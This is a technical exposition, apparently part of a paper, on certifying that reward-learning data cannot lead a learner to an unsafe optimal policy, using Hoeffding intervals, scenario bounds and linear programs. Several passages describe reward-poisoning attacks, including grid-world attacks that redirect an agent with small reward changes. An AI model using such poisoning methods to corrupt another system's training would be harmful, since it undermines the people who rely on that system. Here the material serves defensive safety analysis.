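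Shi and Knox choose each question so that either answer leaves some weights possible, which means the answers never conflict and the final set is never empty. But the person never gets a question whose answer could reveal an earlier mistake, so the absence of conflict is no evidence that the answers are right.

For these reasons, the data system must have a solution before anyone adds the condition that a bad policy is optimal. One linear program can check this, either with no objective or by minimizing the total slack, which shows how far the data are from consistent. When the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, substituting it into every inequality is a better check. If it satisfies them all, the system has a solution. If it violates one, some assumption about the person is wrong, even if other rewards fit. The true reward always satisfies an error budget centred on itself, because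 its error is zero. The reward found at this stage is worth keeping with any later certificate, since a reader can substitute it into the data system and confirm that the certificate does not rest on contradictory data.

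## Allowing for sampling error and noisy answers

The data system treats each label and answer as fixed. In practice, people label an action only a few times, their answers vary, and another sample of the same size would give different inequalities. A certificate needs to allow for both the noisy answers and the sampling error.

"The reward fits the data" can mean three things. Sample fit means the learned reward satisfies the inequalities written from the observed data, which anyone can check by substitution. Population fit means it would also agree with fresh data from the same source. Coverage means the true reward satisfies the same inequalities.

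A learner that memorises its labels and guesses everywhere else has sample fit without population fit. If raters systematically favour long answers, a learned reward can predict new ratings almost perfectly even though the inequalities exclude the true reward. This is population fit without coverage. Requiring only that every reward lie between 0 and 1 may guarantee coverage, but it does not show whether a learned reward predicts anything.

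A certificate applies to every reward that satisfies the inequalities, so it applies to the learned reward if that reward fits the sample. Coverage matters when nobody knows the true reward, because the inequalities then also provide the evidence about which policies are bad.

### Intervals from counts

A concentration inequality limits the chance that a sample average lands far from the average it estimates. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent ratings between 0 and 1,

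```
P( |observed mean − true mean| ≥ w ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nw²)
```

A certificate uses several intervals at once and needs all of them to hold. The chance that at least one of K intervals fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at δ, give each interval a failure probability of δ/K and solve for the half-width:

```
w = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )
```

This gives the same kind of interval as before, two linear inequalities per action, but the tolerance now comes from the number of labels.

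This example again has three actions, but their true rewards are unknown and lie between 0 and 1. Their ratings average 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and we want all three intervals to contain the true rewards simultaneously with 95% probability. Then K = 3, δ = 0.05 and ln(2K/δ) = ln 120 ≈ 4.79.

| Action | Labels | Observed mean | Half-width | Interval, cut off at 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0.9 | 0.219 | 0.681 to 1 |
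| Second | 40 | 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.455 to 0.945 |
| Third | 10 | 0.1 | 0.489 | 0 to 0.589 |
| Third, with fewer labels | 5 | 0.1 | 0.692 | 0 to 0.792 |

With ten labels for the third action, its upper limit is 0.589, below the first action's lower limit of 0.681, so no reward inside the intervals makes the third action optimal. If the third action is the only unsafe one, the data are safe. With five labels, its upper limit rises to 0.792 and the data are no longer certified as safe, even though the other 90 labels are unchanged. The reward (0.7, 0.5, 0.75), for example, now lies inside the intervals and makes the third action optimal. In both cases the intervals of the first two actions overlap, so the data do not determine which of those two is better.

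The 95% means that if people repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the resulting sets of intervals would contain all three true rewards. This requires independent ratings and label counts fixed in advance. With the same averages, eight labels on the third action would have been enough for the certificate. But an analyst who checks after each new label and stops as soon as the certificate appears is more likely to get a false one, and has to divide δ among the checks. Rater bias needs a separate allowance. If raters may underrate the third action by 0.1 on average, its upper limit rises from 0.589 to 0.689, which is enough to lose the certificate. More labels would narrow the interval but would not reduce this allowance.

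Requiring many intervals to hold at once widens each one only moderately. With 128 state-action pairs instead of three, the half-width for ten labels rises from 0.489 to 0.653. But halving a width takes four times as many labels.

If a single error budget replaced these intervals, the certificate would fail, because all the error could then fall on one rarely labelled action. The three half-widths average 0.256 when weighted by the actions' shares of the labels (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), and a budget of that size allows an error of 0.256/0.1 = 2.56 on the third action.

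Bounding the difference between two means directly sometimes works better than using a separate interval for each. If the analyst decides before seeing the data that only the gap between the first and third actions matters, Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to the difference of their means. With 50 and 5 labels, the true gap is then at least 0.8 − 0.574 = 0.226 with 95% confidence. This single linear inequality restores the certificate that was lost with the intervals. The intervals gave a weaker result because they allow for both means being far off in the harmful direction at once, which is unlikely.

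Small errors need not change the decision. In *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear programs with an unknown cost vector, if exact measurements would be enough to find the optimal decision, then measurements with sufficiently small noise still lead to an optimal one. For instance, if the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0 and every error is below 0.1, the first action still has the highest estimated reward. But the amount of noise that can be tolerated depends on the unknown costs, so this result does not replace the intervals.

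An action with no labels gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Demonstrations may miss some states because there were too few runs. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that if the expert can reach m states, and each run visits any given one with probability at least p, then the chance that N runs miss at least one is at most m(1 − p)ᴺ. With 32 states and p = 0.01, about 650 runs bring this bound below 5%.

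### Noisy comparisons

The true reward can violate a comparison just because the person made a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who compares two runs whose true returns differ by 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time. 100 such comparisons will almost certainly include mistakes, and with no slack the true reward violates the inequality that each mistake produces.

Giving every comparison the same slack works poorly. To keep the true reward in the set, the slack must exceed the true difference in return wherever the person answered wrongly. For 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, a union bound gives a slack of ln 20,000, or about 9.9, a difference at which the person errs about once in 20,000 answers. A learned reward can then contradict any answer by up to 9.9 and still fit, so the comparisons exclude no rewards unless returns vary by more than that.

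Repeating each question works better, because a single wrong answer can no longer decide the outcome. If the chance of preferring a run never falls as its advantage in true return grows, and swapping the two runs swaps the probabilities, then a run that people prefer more than half the time has the higher true return. The Bradley–Terry model and many others meet these conditions. If 16 of 20 independent answers favour one run, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate above 0.526 with 95% confidence, which justifies the zero-slack inequality. With 15 of 20, the lower limit is 0.476, and the analyst should leave the inequality out. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious here, and an exact binomial test would accept 15. The method assumes that all the answers reflect one reward. If people want different things, the majority's preferences may not fit any consistent reward.

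### What a sample of comparisons guarantees

Most datasets ask each question once. For these, Kim, Zhang and colleagues give a theorem about population fit. Call a comparison a violation if the learned reward scores the rejected run above the preferred one by the slack ξ or more. If a reward has no violations among N comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

```
P( violation on a new comparison ) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )
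```

The new comparison must come from the same source, with the pair chosen in the same way and the same kind of person answering. The bound does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model or on the number of states. With 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.9%.

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the reward were fixed before data collection, but a learner picks its reward afterwards, so the resulting limit on violations can be far too low. For example, suppose there are 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, people always prefer the first answer, and the sample contains 100 questions drawn at random. A reward that ranks the answers correctly for the sampled questions and backwards for all the others has no violations in the sample. The formula gives a limit of 12% on the rate of new violations, but the true rate is at least 90%.

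The scenario approach, a method from optimisation under uncertainty, handles solutions chosen after seeing the data by solving a convex program with N randomly sampled constraints and bounding the violation probability, the chance that the solution breaks a fresh constraint. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains the role of support constraints, the sampled constraints whose removal would improve the optimum. A convex program with d unknowns has at most d of them, so at most d comparisons determine the chosen reward and the rest act as a test set. The standard guarantee is that the chance of the violation probability exceeding v is at most the chance of fewer than d successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability v.

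*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the conditions: the problem must be convex, have a solution for every possible sample, and have only one optimum. Contradictory answers with margins break the second condition, and a dummy objective breaks the third. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) apply the approach to continuous states and actions in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*. There the optimality conditions form an infinite family of inequalities, so the program can include only a random sample of them.

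Even this guarantee is too weak for a safety test, because it covers only the reward that the program returns, while a certificate must cover every reward that fits. Suppose there are 20 unknown rewards and no slack, and violations on new comparisons should stay below 10% with 95% confidence. For a reward fixed in advance, the formula of Kim, Zhang and colleagues requires 150 comparisons. (An exact calculation requires only 29, since 0.9²⁹ is below 0.05.) For the single reward that an optimisation picks, the scenario bound requires about 280. For all rewards that fit the sample simultaneously, a standard bound from statistical learning theory requires about 4,200.

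None of these figures limits regret. Suppose that one comparison in 1,000 involves the third action, and the rest compare the first two. A sample of 1,000 comparisons then has a 37% chance of missing the third action. If it does, a learned reward that ranks the third action highest can fit the whole sample and be wrong on only 0.1% of new comparisons. Yet the optimal policy for that reward is the worst one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result for comparisons has no optimality guarantee. Using violations to bound regret requires knowing how well the comparisons cover the actions that an optimised policy might take.

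### What a sample of demonstrations guarantees

For demonstrations, Kim, Zhang and colleagues do prove something about returns. They estimate both the expert's occupancy measure and the transition probabilities from N independent runs of H steps each. Because of estimation error, the expert's true behaviour may break the estimated flow equations, so they loosen those equations by an amount that shrinks as N grows. Then, for any learned reward in the resulting set, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

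```
R̂·η_E ≥ R̂·η − error     for every competing occupancy measure η

error = g + (1 + B)γᴴ
          + (1 − γᴴ) √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )
          + B (1 − γᴴ) √( 2 |S||A| ln(2/δ) / N )
```

Here η_E is the expert's occupancy measure, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each occupancy measure sums to 1. On every state-action pair the expert visits, a competitor's occupancy is at most B times the expert's. The term g is the duality gap that the analyst allows. The term with (1 + B)γᴴ accounts for the error from cutting the runs off at step H. The first square root is the sampling error in the expert's own return. The last term is the sampling error in the competitors' returns, and it is usually the largest of the sampling terms because a competitor's return may depend heavily on pairs that the expert rarely visited.

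The paper's experiments used γ = 0.95, H = 20 and B = 100. The cut-off term alone is then 101 × 0.358, or about 36, while no two returns can differ by more than 2. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in that setting, however many runs there are. Runs of 180 steps would reduce the cut-off term to 0.01. With 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.1, it would then take about 120 million runs to reduce the last term to 0.1. The linear programs did well in those experiments, so the bound is far from tight.

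The proof again treats the reward as fixed in advance, but this is easy to fix here. Returns are linear in the reward, so checking the corners of the box of possible rewards is enough. This changes ln(2/δ) to ln(4/δ) in the last term and introduces |S||A| into the other square root.

A larger limitation is that the theorem's conclusion doesn't guarantee low regret. It shows that the expert does nearly as well as its competitors under the learned reward, but regret depends on how well a policy that is optimal under the learned reward does under the true reward. For example, the zero reward satisfies the conclusion perfectly even though it makes every policy optimal, including the worst.

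### Estimated transition probabilities

A one-step decision has no transitions to estimate. In longer problems, the transition probabilities multiply the unknown values V in the inequalities, so an error in estimating them changes the coefficients of V, and the effect of that error depends on V.

If the rewards are between 0 and 1, this effect has a limit that does not depend on V. Let τ̂ be the estimated transition probabilities, and let b(s,a) be an upper limit on the total absolute error, Σ |τ̂(s′|s,a) − τ(s′|s,a)|. The errors sum to zero, so they can shift the expected next value by at most half of b(s,a) times the range of V, and that range is at most 1/(1 − γ). The demonstration inequality therefore stays linear if one loosens it to

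```
V(s) − γ Σ τ̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≥ R̂(s,a) − γ b(s,a) / (2(1 − γ))
```

Every reward that satisfies the inequality with the true probabilities also satisfies this looser one. A certificate for all rewards that satisfy the looser inequality is therefore valid for the exact set too, provided that the expert's estimated visit counts have their own error allowance.

With γ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the allowance is 0.05. With the same b and γ = 0.95, it is 0.95, nearly the whole range of the reward. By a standard bound, it takes about 6,000 observed transitions per state-action pair to reach b = 0.1 for all 128 pairs of a 32-state problem with 95% joint confidence. For a pair with no observed transitions, b is 2 and the inequality constrains almost nothing.

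In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) construct two sets of rewards from a fixed dataset. With high probability, one lies inside the true feasible reward set and the other contains it. A safety test needs the containing set. Deciding exactly whether a reward belongs to that set is a bilinear problem, because unknown probabilities multiply unknown values, and bilinear problems are hard in general. They therefore let the probabilities differ between the two sides of each inequality. This makes the check fast and enlarges the containing set, so a certificate for the larger set would still be valid. But the check handles only one given reward at a time, and a safety test has to search through every reward in the set.

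They also show that expert data alone can establish little. If the only data are a deterministic expert's runs, they don't show where other actions lead. A reward that is certain to make the expert optimal must then give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. Such a reward cannot represent the expert giving up immediate reward for a better position later.

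How many samples does it take to pin down the whole feasible reward set? Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound for problems with H steps, S states and A actions, where the learner may query any state and action and see a random next state. The estimate has to be within α of the true set, which means that every reward in either set has a partner in the other that differs by at most α in each entry. If this must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, then for any method there is a problem on which the expected number of samples is at least

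```
(1/512) · (H² S A / α²) · ( ½ ln(1/δ) + S/5 )
```

This applies when the transition probabilities are the same at every step. If they change from step to step, H² becomes H³ and 1/512 becomes 1/1024. The theorem requires δ ≤ 1/32, S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 12. It assumes that the expert's policy is already known, so samples are needed only to learn the transitions. In one of the hard cases in the proof, every action except one leads to either of two states with equal probability. The remaining action reaches the first state slightly more often, and the learner has to identify that action.

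With 32 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, α = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the bound is about 81,000 samples. Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every pair equally often matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. The constants differ greatly, though, and their guarantee for the same case requires about 17 billion samples. A safety certificate has a different sample requirement, because it only has to rule out the rewards that make a bad policy optimal. In the three-action example, 100 labels were enough to do this.

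Estimating the whole set behaves predictably when rewards can take any value between −1 and 1. If the expert's actions are known and the total transition error is at most 0.01 for each state-action pair, then with 20 steps the set moves by at most 0.33 in any entry. Extra restrictions on the reward can remove this stability. In one example from Metelli and colleagues, rewards depend only on the state, and the expert's action leads to one of two states slightly more often than the alternative action does. The expert's choice then implies that this state is worth at least as much as the other. If a small estimation error makes the expert's action appear to lead there less often than the alternative, the inequality reverses. In another example, the reward must give the expert's action a set margin over the others, and an equally small error leaves the estimated set empty. So the margins that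 make certification possible also make the data system sensitive to errors in the estimated transitions.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), which infers players' rewards from how they play, accounts for transition error in its bound on the reward set. Its method needs more samples when the feature matrix is ill-conditioned, as happens when some features nearly duplicate others.

### Choosing the slack

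Too little slack excludes the true reward, and too much destroys the certificate. Suppose that the first action truly beats the third by 1, and an analyst writes the comparison with a margin of 1.2 and a slack of ξ:

```
R̂₁ − R̂₃ ≥ 1.2 − ξ
```

If ξ is below 0.2, the true reward violates the inequality. If ξ is 1.2 or more, a learned reward may rank the two actions equally, and the third action can be optimal. Only the values in between give a valid certificate, and finding them requires knowing something about the true gap.

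For demonstrations, the effect of a small slack depends on the discount factor γ. Kamoutsi and colleagues allow a slack of ξ in the duality gap and in every one-step inequality. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring the expert to be within (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) × ξ of optimal. The factor grows from 3 at γ = 0.5 to 21 at γ = 0.95 because the one-step errors accumulate over the run.

The scale of the rewards also matters. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues require the rewards to sum to 1, so each one is small. They prove that a new demonstrator will shrink the reward set if the declared limit on that person's shortfall is below the share of their visits that go to new pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. If 100 pairs are covered and 20% of the visits go to new pairs, the limit must be below 0.002. A demonstrator with a looser limit may still shrink the set, but the theorem does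 not guarantee it.

We may also know that a demonstrator falls short by at least some amount. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the set of rewards under which the shortfall lies between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit is linear in R̂ and V, as before. The lower limit requires that some policy beat the demonstrator by a given amount, and since that policy may differ between rewards, the set need not be convex. A linear test can omit the lower limit, which enlarges the set and keeps any certificate valid.

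The safest course is to calculate the slack from the counts and a confidence level chosen in advance, add an explicit allowance for bias, and not change it afterwards. If the data system then has no solution, the likelier explanation is that an assumption about the people or the transitions is wrong, because with 95% coverage, sampling error alone would exclude the true reward at most one time in twenty. Raising the slack until a solution appears hides that evidence. Lowering it until only a few rewards remain is no better, because the true reward may not be among them.

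## Searching for a reward that fits the data and makes a bad policy optimal

The data system describes which rewards a learner could end up with. To test safety, the analyst adds the condition that some unsafe policy is optimal under the learned reward, then searches for a reward that satisfies both the system and this condition. Suppose for now that the analyst knows the true reward R, as in a simulation or a benchmark. The analyst can then compute the regret of any policy and tell which policies are unsafe. The next step is to find how wrong the learned reward must be for each unsafe policy to become optimal.

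Researchers who study reward poisoning already do nearly the same calculation. In reward poisoning, an attacker tries to make a learner adopt a chosen policy by changing the rewards in its training set as little as possible. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) formulates such an attack as a convex program with linear constraints. In reward learning, scarce or noisy data can produce the errors without an attacker.

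### Listing the unsafe policies

The test only needs to check deterministic policies, because whenever an unsafe policy is optimal under a learned reward, some deterministic optimal policy has at least as much regret. The argument uses the faces and corners of the polytope for a fixed R̂, so it holds however the data limit R̂, whether through an error budget, comparisons or anything else. It assumes that training maximises only the learned return. If training also penalises moving away from the starting policy, the best policy is usually a randomised one away from the corners, so checking deterministic policies is no longer enough.

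To make the list, the analyst uses two linear programs to find the highest and lowest true returns, computes the return R·η of each deterministic policy, and keeps those whose normalised regret is at least the limit. In the three-action problem, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a limit of 0.5, only the third action is on the list.

### The system for one unsafe policy

Let π be a policy on the list, and let z(s,a) be the reward perturbation, so that R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + z(s,a). The unknowns in the unsafe system for π are the perturbations z(s,a), a value V(s) for each state, and the absolute errors e(s,a).

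```
V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≥ R(s,a) + z(s,a)               for every s and a
V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) = R(s,π(s)) + z(s,π(s))      for every s that π visits
e(s,a) ≥ z(s,a)  and  e(s,a) ≥ −z(s,a)                     for every s and a
Σ D(s,a) e(s,a) ≤ ε
```

The lines involving V are Bellman inequalities. They are the dual constraints with R̂ as the reward, so μ·V is an upper bound on the learned return of every policy. The equalities make π reach that bound, because every step in the proof of the bound then holds with equality for π.

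Conversely, suppose π is optimal under R̂. Set V(s) to the best learned return obtainable from s. All the inequalities then hold. The equalities also hold, because a policy that is optimal from the start must act optimally in every state it reaches. The system therefore has a solution if and only if some learned reward within the budget makes π optimal.

The single equation μ·V = R̂·η can replace all the equalities. It is the duality-gap constraint that Kim, Zhang and colleagues use for expert demonstrations, but with the gap set to zero and the unsafe policy replacing the expert.

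With 32 states and 4 actions, the system has 288 unknowns and 385 lines, which is small for a modern solver. Every line is linear because R, τ, D and π are fixed numbers. In *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, Buchheim and Duer (2025) study whether a linear program can be adjusted to make a chosen solution optimal. They show that for a single, fully specified solution and a program in the form used here (equations plus non-negative variables), the question reduces to whether a system of linear constraints is feasible, which a computer can decide in polynomial time.

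This depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies attacks on both the rewards and the transitions, and finds that the problem is convex when only the rewards change but generally non-convex when the transitions change.

Other data constraints can replace or supplement the error budget. Intervals, comparisons and bounds are all linear in R̂, so they can be added as extra inequalities.

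### The safety threshold

Instead of fixing ε and asking whether a solution exists, we can drop the budget line and minimise the weighted error:

```
minimise  Σ D(s,a) e(s,a)     subject to the remaining lines
```

The minimum is the threshold of π, the smallest average error at which π becomes optimal. It always exists, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and the error cannot be negative. Ma and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any deterministic policy, some change of the rewards makes it the only optimal one.

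The safety threshold is the smallest of these minima over all unsafe policies. If the budget is below the threshold, no witness exists and the data are safe. Otherwise, the solution for the unsafe policy whose minimum equals the threshold is a witness.

In the three-action problem, the system for the third action has a single value V:

```
V ≥ 1 + z₁
V ≥ 0.8 + z₂
V = z₃
```

The learned reward for the third action must be at least as high as the rewards for the other two. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, raising it from 0 to 1 gives a weighted error of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the first action's reward were lowered too, the third could be raised by less, but each unit of lowering would add 0.5 to the error and remove only 0.1. The threshold is therefore 0.1, and the witness is the reward (1, 0.8, 1).

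Now suppose the analyst collects 90 more labels, all on the first two actions, so the counts go from 5, 4 and 1 to 60, 39 and 1. The weights become 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The extra labels may help the learner fit the first two actions better and so allow a smaller budget, but the average error must now be below 0.01 to certify these data.

Raising the regret limit removes policies from the list, so the threshold rises or stays the same. With the original weights, making the second action optimal takes a budget of 0.08, and making the third optimal takes 0.1. Below 0.08, every optimal policy therefore has zero regret. From 0.08 up to 0.1, the worst possible regret is 0.2, and at 0.1 it jumps to 1. The rough guarantee from data coverage applied to a regret limit of 0.5 only for budgets under 0.05, half the 0.1 that the exact calculation allows.

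Such jumps are typical. Karwowski and colleagues describe one in a problem with two states and two actions. As the proxy reward turns away from the true one, the optimal policy stays at one corner of the polytope, then jumps to another.

A constant reward gives a quick upper limit on the threshold. If the learned reward is 0.8 for all three actions, the average error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18, and every policy is optimal under it, including the worst. These data are therefore unsafe for any regret limit up to 1 when the error budget is 0.18 or more.

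### A problem with two states

When actions affect later states, an error on one state-action pair can count several times. For example, suppose a problem has states 0 and 1, starts in state 0 and has a discount factor of 0.5. The letters a, b, c and d name four actions.

| State | Action | Next state | True reward | Data weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | b | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
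| 1 | c | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | d | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The best policy always takes action a and earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Two of the four deterministic policies begin with action a, and they behave identically because they never reach state 1.

| Policy | Discounted uses of a, b, c, d | True return | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a,c) or (a,d) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (b,c) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
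| (b,d) | 0, 4/3, 0, 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

For any regret limit above 0 and up to 1, the unsafe policies are (b,c), which moves to state 1 and stays there, and (b,d), which goes back and forth.

Start with (b,c). Its equalities give V(1) = 2 R̂(c) and V(0) = R̂(b) + R̂(c). Substituting these into the inequalities for the other two actions leaves

```
R̂(b) + R̂(c) ≥ 2 R̂(a)             (a is no better in state 0)
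3 R̂(c) ≥ R̂(b) + 2 R̂(d)           (d is no better in state 1)
```

With R̂(a) at its true value of 1, the rewards for b and c must add up to at least 2, and each unit adds 0.1 to the objective. Lowering R̂(a) by 1 would remove the need for those 2 units but would add 0.7. The minimum value of the objective is therefore 0.2. One solution that reaches it sets the rewards for a, b, c and d to 1, 1, 1 and 0, which also satisfies the second inequality.

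For (b,d), the equalities give V(0) = (4 R̂(b) + 2 R̂(d))/3 and V(1) = (2 R̂(b) + 4 R̂(d))/3, and the inequalities become

```
2 R̂(b) + R̂(d) ≥ 3 R̂(a)           (a is no better in state 0)
R̂(b) + 2 R̂(d) ≥ 3 R̂(c)           (c is no better in state 1)
```

Action b now counts double, so raising R̂(b) meets the first inequality with the least error. R̂(b) has to reach 1.5, which adds an error of 0.15. The second inequality then holds too, since 1.5 ≥ 0.

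The safety threshold is the smaller of the two figures, 0.15, and the data are safe only for budgets below that. The witness changes a single number:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average error is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. Under the learned reward, V(0) = 2 and V(1) = 1. In state 0, action a gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and b gives 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so they are equally good. In state 1, d gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 and c gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so d is better. The policy (b,d) is therefore optimal under the learned reward, but its true return is 0.

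A smaller reward error is enough to make going back and forth attractive than to make moving to state 1 and staying attractive, because going back and forth uses the overrated action b repeatedly. Its discounted count of b is 4/3 rather than 1, so an error of 1.5 on b adds 2 to its learned return. An analyst who checked only the policy that stays in state 1 would put the threshold at 0.2 and mistakenly certify a budget of 0.18.

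With the witness, a randomised policy can also be optimal and have positive regret. Suppose the system takes a or b with equal probability whenever it is in state 0, and d in state 1. Its discounted uses of a, b and d are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. This is a mixture of always taking a, with weight 0.4, and (b,d), with weight 0.6. Its learned return is 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, so it too is optimal, and its regret is 0.6. As expected, a deterministic policy in the mixture, (b,d), is also optimal and has more regret.

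Minimising absolute errors tends to give witnesses like this one, with large changes in a few entries and none elsewhere. Ma and colleagues note the same effect in attacks on training data, which are easier to carry out and harder to detect when they alter only a few items. In their setting every training item has its own reward, and they prove that an attacker loses nothing by shifting the rewards of all items for one state-action pair by the same amount. The total absolute change divided by the number of items then equals the D-weighted error.

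Their grid-world experiments suggest that small changes to the rewards can be enough to redirect a policy. In one grid, an attack that sent the agent along a longer route to the more valuable of two goals changed the rewards by 0.38 in Euclidean norm, compared with 11.09 for the original reward vector. In another, a change of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original, made the agent follow a different path to the same goal. The changes were larger near the start, where rewards contribute more to the return. In both cases the optimiser chose the most effective change possible, as the worst-case definition of safety also assumes.

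### A cheap lower bound

The coverage bound on regret, rearranged, also gives a lower bound on a policy's threshold without solving a linear program:

```
threshold of π ≥ (true return lost by π) / (largest value of |η(s,a) − η*(s,a)| / D(s,a))
```

where η* is the occupancy measure of the best policy. For (b,d) the largest ratio is (4/3)/0.1, or about 13.3, and the bound is 2/13.3 = 0.15. For (b,c) it is 2/10 = 0.2. Both match the exact thresholds.

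The bound can be too low when several policies are better than the unsafe one. Suppose that three actions have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and data weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Underrating the first action enough to make the third look equally good takes an error of only 0.1. But the third action is optimal only if the learner underrates both good actions, so its threshold is 0.2. The linear program accounts for all the better policies at once.

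Ma and colleagues give a different kind of bound, based on how far the policy's action falls short of the best action in the policy's worst state. For (b,d) this shortfall is 1.5. As their required margin shrinks to zero, the bounds put the threshold between 0.0375 and 1.125, which is too wide a range to decide much here.

### States that the policy never visits

The unsafe system has equalities only for states that π visits, whereas Ma and colleagues require the target policy to be best in every state. This difference can change the threshold. For example, the policy (a,c) is optimal from the start under the true reward, so its threshold should be 0. But in state 1, which the policy never visits, taking d and returning would be better than taking c. Making c optimal there requires raising its reward by 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.05.

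The safety threshold is the same either way, as long as the list contains every deterministic policy. If an unsafe policy is optimal from the start, some other policy on the list takes the same actions in the states the unsafe policy visits and acts optimally everywhere else. But using equalities only in the states π visits lets the analyst keep just one policy from each group whose members differ only in unvisited states. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) likewise imposes its conditions only on the states that the target policy visits.

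The inequalities for unvisited states cannot be dropped, however. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares π only with policies that differ from it in one action, which for 32 states and 4 actions leaves 96 comparisons instead of billions of billions. But the paper assumes that every policy visits every state, and without that assumption the shortcut can fail. Suppose that the learned rewards for a, b, c and d are 1, 0, 0 and 4. Then (a,c) earns 2, and changing only one of its actions never helps, since (b,c) earns 0 and (a,d) earns 2. Changing both gives (b,d), which earns 8/3. The Bellman inequalities show that (a,c) is not optimal, because they require V(1) to be at least 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Taking b is then worth at least 2.5, which is more than the 2 that (a,c) earns.

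### Ties

At the witness for (b,d), actions a and b are equally good. Whenever the error budget is the only constraint and the threshold is above zero, the witness with the smallest error makes the bad policy exactly as good as some policy that behaves differently. If the bad policy were strictly better than all such policies, the perturbation could shrink slightly and the bad policy would still be optimal, so the error would not be minimal.

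With an error budget, it makes almost no difference whether a learner breaks the tie in favour of a. Raising the learned reward of every action that the bad policy takes by a small amount t makes its behaviour the only optimal one and adds at most t to the average error. In the two-state problem, a reward of 1.51 for b is enough. The error is then 0.151, and (b,d) earns about 2.013, against 2 for always taking a. A learner that breaks ties in favour of a would therefore be safe at a budget of exactly 0.15, but not at any larger budget. The small increase also helps with rounding, since a solver may return 1.4999999 instead of 1.5, and a planning program would then choose a.

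Other data constraints can make ties matter much more. For example, the three-action problem could also include a comparison without a margin, in which somebody says that the first action is at least as good as the third. The reward (1, 0.8, 1) satisfies this comparison, so the threshold is still 0.1, but no learned reward can now rank the third action strictly above the first. These data are therefore safe at any budget for a learner that always breaks ties in favour of the first action, but they are unsafe at budgets of 0.1 and above under the pessimistic definition.

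Strict inequalities would exclude ties, but there may then be no smallest error. Any reward above 1.5 for b would work, and there is no smallest such number. Ma and colleagues use a fixed margin instead. In their two-state example, staying has reward 1 and moving has reward 0 in both states, and the attacker wants the agent always to move. With a margin of 1, the smallest successful attack swaps the two rewards. Changes half as large would already create a tie, so the margin doubles the change required. An analyst who added such a margin to a safety test would overestimate the threshold and could certify unsafe data.

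*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also uses a small margin, in a linear program that searches for a reward that ranks a set of policies in a given order. There, the margin usefully excludes the all-zero reward.

Buchheim and Duer handle strict inequalities by making the margin a variable, maximising it, and checking whether the maximum is above zero. For a single target this is still one linear program. They call the scenario optimistic when only one optimal solution has to be in the target set, because whoever adjusts the program wants to hit the target. In a safety test the target is an unsafe policy, so their optimistic scenario corresponds to a pessimistic definition of safety.

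Ties also cause trouble when checking a single reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) test whether a robot's reward is aligned with a human's, meaning that every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. They require each of the human's best actions to be strictly better under the robot's reward than each inferior one, because the human's best policy is also optimal under the zero reward and under rewards that tie good and bad policies. A reward that passes cannot be a witness, whatever the regret limit. The test can be very short when robot and human use the same reward features. In one grid world with water to avoid, two comparisons of paths are enough to verify any robot that plans optimally. Their test checks one reward at a time, whereas solving the unsafe system means searching all the rewards that the data allow.

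### Actions with no data

If D(s,a) = 0, the learned reward for that action can take any value without worsening the fit to the data. In the three-action problem, leaving the third action without labels reduces its threshold to 0.

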